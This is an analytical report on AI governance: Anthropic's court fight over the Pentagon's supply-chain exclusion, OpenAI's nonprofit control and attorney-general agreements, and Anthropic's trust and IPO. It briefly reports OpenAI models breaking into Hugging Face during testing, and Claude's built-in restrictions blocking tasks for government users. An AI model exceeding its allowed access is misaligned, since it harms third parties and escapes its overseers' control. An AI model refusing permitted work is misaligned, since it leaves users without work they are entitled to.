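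The $200 million agreement was a small part of what Anthropic could lose. The company estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department, and cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it, worried about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic made its estimate for a lawsuit, but the district court noted that the government had not rebutted it. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that its federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Lin attributed this to the preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued on 26 March that blocked most of the measures.

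### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because each statute has its own route for appeals. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
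| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | The department gave prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Judgment for Anthropic on most claims | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Michael's memorandum said that the company's risk level had risen partly because it was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". It also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also ruled that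 Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The department could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit took a different view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It found that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive, so the risk depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought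 Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception.

The difference in statutory wording explains part of the conflict, since an American supplier is harder to classify as "an adversary" than as "any person". But the courts also saw the facts differently. A model can be trained to refuse requests as well as restricted by contract, so the appeals court was right that a supplier's choices can affect what a model does. That point supports the department's case less on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because the district court found that Anthropic had imposed those two limits only by contract. In one incident that the government repeatedly cited, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the version made for national security work.

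The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict, according to the order as quoted in Clearinghouse's court case database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic won against the broader measures, but it remains excluded from the department's supply chain under the 2018 act. On 13 October, the company asked the appeals court to reconsider (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

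In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court, which had not decided by 20 November, would probably rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though Henderson's dissent contains an argument the full court could use for reversal.

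The department has meanwhile been replacing Claude. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September, Vincent reported that the move off Claude was nearly complete (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Even if Anthropic won in court, the department would not have to resume using Claude.

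Anthropic's limits still determine what the company will sell, but they may no longer restrain the Defense Department. Hegseth wants the department's suppliers to accept any lawful use, so Anthropic's refusal could leave the military relying on models from companies that impose fewer restrictions.

### Should a supplier limit lawful use?

The department mainly argues that elected officials and the law set limits on the armed forces, and that a company voters did not choose should not add its own. The department also said that it had no plans for the uses Anthropic wanted to prohibit. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

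There is also a practical argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, wrote that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The best evidence for this is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting, where he said Anthropic told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. No commander could depend on that during an attack. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

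These are good reasons to choose another supplier. They do not justify barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, and the department had given the company a top-secret clearance despite the limits. "Lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the main US rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite on its own, much as a company can rewrite its safety framework. Anthropic's contractual limit would still have applied after such a change. Still, a society that wants firm limits on its armed forces would do better to legislate than to rely on one supplier's terms, which its next chief executive might drop.

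### Why Anthropic's limits held

Anthropic's limits were narrow enough that it could keep them and still sell Claude for nearly everything the department wanted to do, whereas OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" would have excluded most of that business. Narrow limits were also easier to defend in public, especially once the department had said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited.

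The contract helped because the department needed Anthropic's consent to change the terms, while OpenAI and Google could revise their policies alone. But the contract did not oblige Anthropic to keep the limits, and the company could have agreed to drop them at any point in the negotiations.

Public attention made it harder for Anthropic to back down, particularly after Amodei's statement on 26 February. It probably did not cause the company's resistance, because Anthropic had been defending the same limits privately since December. It may also have made the punishment worse, if Lin was right that the government was reacting to the publicity.

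The evidence on outside support for Anthropic is mixed. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities, but the customers who wrote about the designation were mostly worried about being associated with the company. Less is known about how much Anthropic's own staff influenced the decision. At Google, a staff revolt helped produce the 2018 pledge but did not stop the company from dropping it in 2025.

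The remaining explanation is that Anthropic's leaders believed in the limits. The company told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and its conduct supports this, since it accepted a large risk when it could have signed. Yet on the day Amodei met Hegseth, it also published the policy that dropped its promise to pause. If conviction had been enough, Anthropic might have kept both promises. Most likely, its leaders kept the two military limits because they cared about them and because refusing two uses of Claude did not stop the company from training better models, as a pause would have done.

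### Government pressure and commercial pressure

Anthropic could take the government to court because the pressure came from officials who had issued orders and given reasons. The Constitution restricts how the government may punish speech, and statutes restrict how it may exclude a supplier. A company has no such legal protection when a rival releases a better model or an investor puts money elsewhere. Commercial pressure also tends to build through many small decisions about schedules and budgets, so there is usually no single ultimatum to reject in public.

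The two kinds of pressure overlapped. The $200 million agreement was ordinary business, and Anthropic was prepared to lose it to competitors. This is evidence that a developer will give up some revenue to keep a safety promise, but not much evidence about whether it would keep one that meant losing its place at the frontier. The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology, which gave the company more bargaining power than a developer that had fallen behind its rivals would have had. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

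## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its agreements with two attorneys general

Anthropic's limits on military use lasted because its leaders chose to keep them. OpenAI's structure is supposed to constrain the company even when its executives would choose otherwise. A nonprofit with a charitable mission appoints the directors of the business, and two state attorneys general can go to court if the nonprofit neglects that mission.

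### How a charity came to control a frontier developer

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed far more money for computing power than donors were giving, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary and capped investors' returns. The cap for the earliest backers was 100 times their investment. Any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

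OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by lawyers and a former employee who opposed the later changes, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI.

A charity's directors must serve its purpose, but the people it is meant to help usually cannot sue if the directors neglect that purpose, so the state attorney general acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes those people, in OpenAI's case, as "all of humanity". California also has authority because its charity law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Neither attorney general regulates AI under these laws, but control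 of a frontier developer was one of the charity's most valuable assets, and the laws prevented OpenAI's directors from giving it away as they pleased.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do this, and no shareholder could outvote them. Greg Brockman, whom they removed as chair, resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Some investors considered suing. By 22 November Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

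The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The directors lost because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis put at risk. The episode shows that a board can have complete formal power over a company and be unable to use it. Another such board might not lose, however, since these directors gave the staff almost no explanation and so had little chance of winning them over.

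The new board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) named Altman as a member, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. The Decoder reported that the committee became an independent oversight body that September, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all directors who did not work for OpenAI.

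### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The PBC would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October, after news of the plan came out.

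| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Control of the business | Nonprofit manages it | PBC runs itself | Nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and has a say on safety |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus more shares if the price rises tenfold within 15 years |

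On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it had listened to civic leaders and to the two attorneys general, and Delaware credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's Rob Bonta. Critics were still not satisfied, and ten days later OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations rested on "serious misconceptions".

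So by May OpenAI had already offered nonprofit control, a PBC with the same mission and a large shareholding for the nonprofit. The safety committee existed too, and the later agreement with California says that it "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release. The attorneys general made these arrangements harder to undo. They also obtained several terms that the May announcement had not included:

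- On safety matters, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission.
- The safety committee stays with the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the PBC's board.
- A second nonprofit director must stay off the PBC's board within a year.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before major changes, meet them regularly and publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that these concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI abandoned its original plan before anyone signed, while both officials were reviewing it, and that may have been its largest concession.

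The agreements did not preserve the profit caps. Altman had argued that the caps made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Obsolete, a newsletter by a journalist critical of the deal, replied that the caps matter only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, so investors would push to remove them only if they thought such success was possible. OpenAI had told Bonta that many potential investors declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role. Both arguments can be true, and together they show how much the need for capital shaped the outcome. To get Microsoft's consent, OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, although Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier (Fortune, 2025).

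The recapitalisation took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC.

OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk sued to undo the conversion, remove Altman and Brockman, and obtain tens of billions of dollars in damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

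### Safety decisions and the committee

Paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the central promise. On "safety and security issues", the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Delaware's attorney general describes the same rule. For example, a director may not vote to release a risky model because a month's delay would cost $1 billion in sales.

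The memorandum does not define "safety issue", except to say that the term includes everything the safety committee decides. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. Directors can also restate commercial reasons as reasons about the mission. The same director might argue that OpenAI needs the $1 billion to stay ahead of less careful developers, and that staying ahead is how it makes AGI benefit humanity. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pause, and a director could sincerely believe this argument.

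The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive makes the final decision within management, so the committee can overrule him. In an interview that Fortune (2025) published days after the deal, Kolter said the committee's remit extended beyond existential dangers to the whole range of safety issues that arise when so many people use AI.

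A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC is also supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Under the memorandum, the approval right must be consistent with "current practice", but outsiders do not know what that practice was. Bonta's office must receive the contract and any material amendment to it, so at least one outsider can check the terms.

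It is less clear whether the committee can stop the training or internal testing of a model. The strongest measure in the memorandum is halting a release. The committee oversees development as well as deployment and could argue that stopping a training run counts as a safeguard, but management could dispute this. This matters because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face during testing.

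The attorneys general also required the PBC to publish OpenAI's 2018 charter as the principles it will follow. The charter contains a form of pause commitment. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A lawyer in Delaware's office called the charter one of the key concessions. However, Not For Private Gain points out that the promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI has not explained how it would decide whether a rival qualified.

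### Directors, notice and remedies

The nonprofit has the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole". Under the PBC's certificate, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the nonprofit may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it (66.7 ÷ 74). The nonprofit would also choose any replacements, so shareholders are unlikely to take over the board this way.

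A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, and employees and managers do not count as independent. The PBC's own board decides whether any other relationship could compromise a director's judgment. Obsolete noted that three of the directors OpenAI called independent in 2025 ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or could benefit from its growth.

The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that can vote for directors. The nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the mission or a reduction in its own special rights. The 21 days begin only when the notice is complete, and the office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The notice requirement does not expressly cover a change to the rule on safety decisions, although dropping that rule would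 violate another part of the memorandum.

Notice gives Bonta time to prepare a lawsuit, but not a veto. Members of a nonprofit board committee must also be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior PBC executives must be available every quarter.

Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary sets a fine for a breach. Disputes in California go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. OpenAI therefore cannot rewrite these promises on its own, as it can its Preparedness Framework, and a court can overrule its reading of them. Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had misled him, he could in theory challenge the restructuring itself, but that threat is hard to believe because unwinding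 the deal after investors had committed tens of billions of dollars would be so disruptive. A court order to follow a particular clause, such as the one on the yearly report, is a smaller but more credible sanction.

The attorneys general can also use their general powers over charities. According to Not For Private Gain, they could in principle intervene if the nonprofit kept PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. To win a case against such a release, they would have to find out why the committee allowed it, and the memorandum does not require the committee to record its reasons. When the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November 2026, its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relied on unfair-competition and nuisance law rather than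 on these charity powers.

### Whether the committee has stopped a release

The best evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's sworn testimony in Musk's case in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, that its questions before a final review had led to delays many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. This suggests that the committee does more than approve what management wants. But the models, the dates and the length of the delays are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee prevented anything serious.

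A delay is also a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. Staff have little reason to threaten to resign over a few weeks' wait for one model, which may be why the committee could use its power when the 2023 board could not. The committee's power has not yet faced a comparable test, such as an order to withhold a flagship model for months while rivals sell theirs.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) described this as the company's choice, so the committee is not known to have used its power here. The committee presumably accepted the release of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, despite that model's Critical rating in cybersecurity.

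Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's review of the Hugging Face intrusion. In early September, Not For Private Gain (2026) could not find out whether the committee had known about the warning signs beforehand.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Directors who serve on both boards owe different duties on each, which the memorandum addresses with a yearly training session. The overlap also weakens the nonprofit's power to dismiss PBC directors, because most of the people who hold that power are PBC directors themselves.

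On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that people should judge developers by results that outsiders can verify.

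Christiano's appointment left nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement "at the last minute" and described the timing as looking like public relations after the Hugging Face intrusion. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI acted about seven weeks before the deadline, and Not For Private Gain had asked in 2025 for this kind of appointment, a new director with relevant expertise. The California text is slightly awkward for OpenAI because it refers to a "current" nonprofit director serving only on that board, and Christiano was new. But Delaware asked only for two directors with no seat at the PBC, and even the *Report Card* treats the requirement as met.

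### The critics' findings and OpenAI's answer

Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain went through all 20 commitments.

| Finding | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Nonprofit keeps its controlling shares; committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Committee's approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
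| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; independent majority |
| Uncertain or too early to judge | 3 | Second nonprofit-only director; yearly report; PBC board committees |

Determined critics found no clear breach, but they could confirm compliance with only five commitments. They had to presume compliance with eight more, mostly because the evidence is private. The first annual report was due in late October and could fill some of the gaps.

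The group doubted that OpenAI had complied with the rule on safety decisions, mainly because of the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion is weak evidence of a breach, since safeguards can fail even when directors think only of the mission. The group's complaint about resources is stronger. It found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff to help the safety committee, whose members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

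Under the memorandum, the PBC must provide the staff and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. The nonprofit can therefore get its committee more help by asking for it. The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the memorandum when it says the foundation must staff the committee properly, because the memorandum leaves that to the board's judgment.

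The *OpenAI Report Card* also faults OpenAI for dropping "safety" from its mission. OpenAI did remove safety from a published mission statement, but the memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain rated that commitment as met. The *OpenAI Report Card* is more persuasive on conflicts of interest. It says OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras. This doesn't prove that money influenced a safety decision, but D'Angelo was one of the safety committee's first members, and the independence rule lets the PBC's board decide whether such an interest matters.

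Even a director with no outside investments faces a conflict, because the foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. If halting a release cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $13 billion at the October 2025 valuation. The foundation also has a right to extra shares if the price rises tenfold, which gives it another reason to prefer speed. The committee's members will know about these potential losses, even though they are not allowed to weigh them in a safety decision.

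OpenAI believes the structure works. When the deal closed, Taylor wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" and now had a direct path to major resources. The foundation says that the attorneys general helped strengthen its governance and that it is better off with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. Kolter's testimony and Christiano's appointment support this, since a company that wanted a compliant committee would be unlikely to choose someone who thinks its industry is on a dangerous path.

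Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee and two advisory bodies in October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment teams. They said their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. If staff are afraid to raise concerns, that is a practical problem for the committee, because its part-time directors learn about most dangers from them.

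OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner. Ordinary investors could then own most of the company without controlling it, because only the nonprofit holds the special class of shares that carries the power to appoint directors. The nonprofit's board may give up those shares, but the memorandum would require it to notify Bonta's office 21 days before agreeing to hand over control.

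## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic has no controlling nonprofit. Its nearest equivalent to the OpenAI Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who elect most of its directors. The trust kept that power when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but the listing gave the company's seven co-founders a majority of the votes on nearly everything else.

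### The trustees and their special share

Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so the trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than benefit particular people, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It has five seats. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one vacancy. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

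The trustees' power comes from a single Class T share, which has no economic value or expiry date and lets them elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. At first they could elect only one of five directors, but by October 2026 they could elect four of seven.

The trustees had the right to elect a majority of the board but had filled only three of their four seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Stockholders had elected the other three directors: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. If the two groups had split three to three, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie under the charter at the time.

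Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise, and the 2023 arrangements also entitled them to advance notice of some major board actions. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) described the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. The trust is known to have that power directly only in a few cases that Anthropic's safety policy reserves for it. Otherwise the trustees have to work through the directors they elect.

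### How stockholders can override the trust

The trust's designers gave stockholders a way to change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the designers calling this "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees".

The threshold has changed over time. According to Longterm Wiki, which publishes machine-written summaries, an earlier charter offered two routes. One required approval by 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders, and a further condition. The other required 85% of stockholders' voting power, up from 75% in the trust's early years.

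These figures come from a charter that Anthropic has since replaced. loops found no way for stockholders to override the trust in the version Anthropic adopted in September 2026. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

Anthropic changed its share structure again for the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the new terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the failsafe now belongs mainly to insiders. This would protect the trust against impatient fund managers, but not against Anthropic's leaders if staff support them. Both groups also have money at stake. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the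 offer price, although each has pledged to give away 80% of them.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. The offering came to $81.34 billion, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and almost all the shares were new. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, including money from a simultaneous private sale. Two of its suppliers bought stock, Google about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion.

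The company now has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share, but no more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | No |
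| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The trust and the founders can now together elect every director, so outside investors no longer have a seat of their own. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote. The main exception is that when most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders.

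The founders' control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the Class F share. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a takeover, and the trust would keep its majority. Anthropic also planned for the Class T share going to someone with no commitment to its mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story.

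The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trust's power was meant to make the board more independent of management, but it has also given a senior manager a formal role in choosing board candidates.

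Anthropic's financial commitments may put more pressure on its safety decisions than its new stockholders can. Mowshowitz put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. Revenue was growing by 45% a quarter, and the commitments look more manageable only if growth continues. A long pause could leave Anthropic unable to pay for computing power it had already agreed to buy.

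Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails. The AI research threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is meant to detect this capability.

### What the directors owe, and to whom

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can spend money on safety, but they generally have to justify it as serving stockholders in the long run. Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits over the long term (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

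A director can therefore vote to delay a profitable model because it might harm the public, even if the company never recovers the lost profit. But the duty to balance these interests also protects a director who votes for release, because stockholders' interests count too. The written terms of OpenAI's agreement with California are stricter, since they bar directors from considering stockholders' interests when deciding safety issues.

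The duty is hard to enforce. Delaware law lets only stockholders sue over the balance, and a court will normally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could approve. People harmed by a model cannot sue on this ground unless they own enough shares.

The listing made such a suit easier to bring. Shareholders suing a private PBC must hold at least 2% of its shares, which would have cost $30 billion at Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. If the company is listed, they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A group of concerned investors could easily meet that requirement, though they would still have trouble winning.

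Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that the public benefit duty might lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic priced its shares above its announced range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading. Any discount evidently did not prevent a successful sale, although nobody can know what investors would have paid for the same business as an ordinary company.

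### Liability for a false prospectus

A listing also exposes a company to penalties for misleading investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may also have to pay, unless they show they took reasonable care.

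If a false claim about safety came to light and caused the shares to fall from $83 to $63, buyers of the 980 million shares in the offering could seek up to $19.6 billion in damages. This potential liability gives outsiders a reason to trust factual statements in the prospectus, such as Anthropic's admission in November that it had met its AI research threshold.

Liability adds much less to a promise about the future. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but that broader measures to slow development had to apply to the whole industry. If Anthropic sincerely planned to admit the evaluators and later changed its mind, its statement would still have been true when investors relied on it. A clear warning that safety commitments may change also makes it harder for investors to claim that a later change misled them.

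The law also compensates investors for their losses but does not compensate the public for being put in danger. Dropping an expensive safeguard might raise the share price, leaving investors with no loss to claim. In the two-developer example from the first section, a developer could face a high expected penalty for lying about a safeguard but one close to zero for openly abandoning it.

Liability does not guarantee that a filing will describe the danger fully. Anthropic's filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and understated both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

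### The trust's role when Anthropic dropped the pause

The best-known test of the trust came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy removed Anthropic's promise to pause. Both the first version of the policy and the current one let the board approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could object, but the policy did not give them a veto. There is no known public record of what they advised about version 3.0.

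If the trustees strongly opposed the policy change, they could have tried to replace directors who supported it, but they are not known to have removed anyone over it. Narasimhan, the newest of the three trust-elected directors, joined the board seven weeks after the new policy took effect.

The trustees may have agreed with Anthropic. Their job is to serve the company's purpose, which does not require preserving every earlier promise, and they could have accepted the argument that pausing alone would make the world less safe. But outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees were persuaded or objected and lost.

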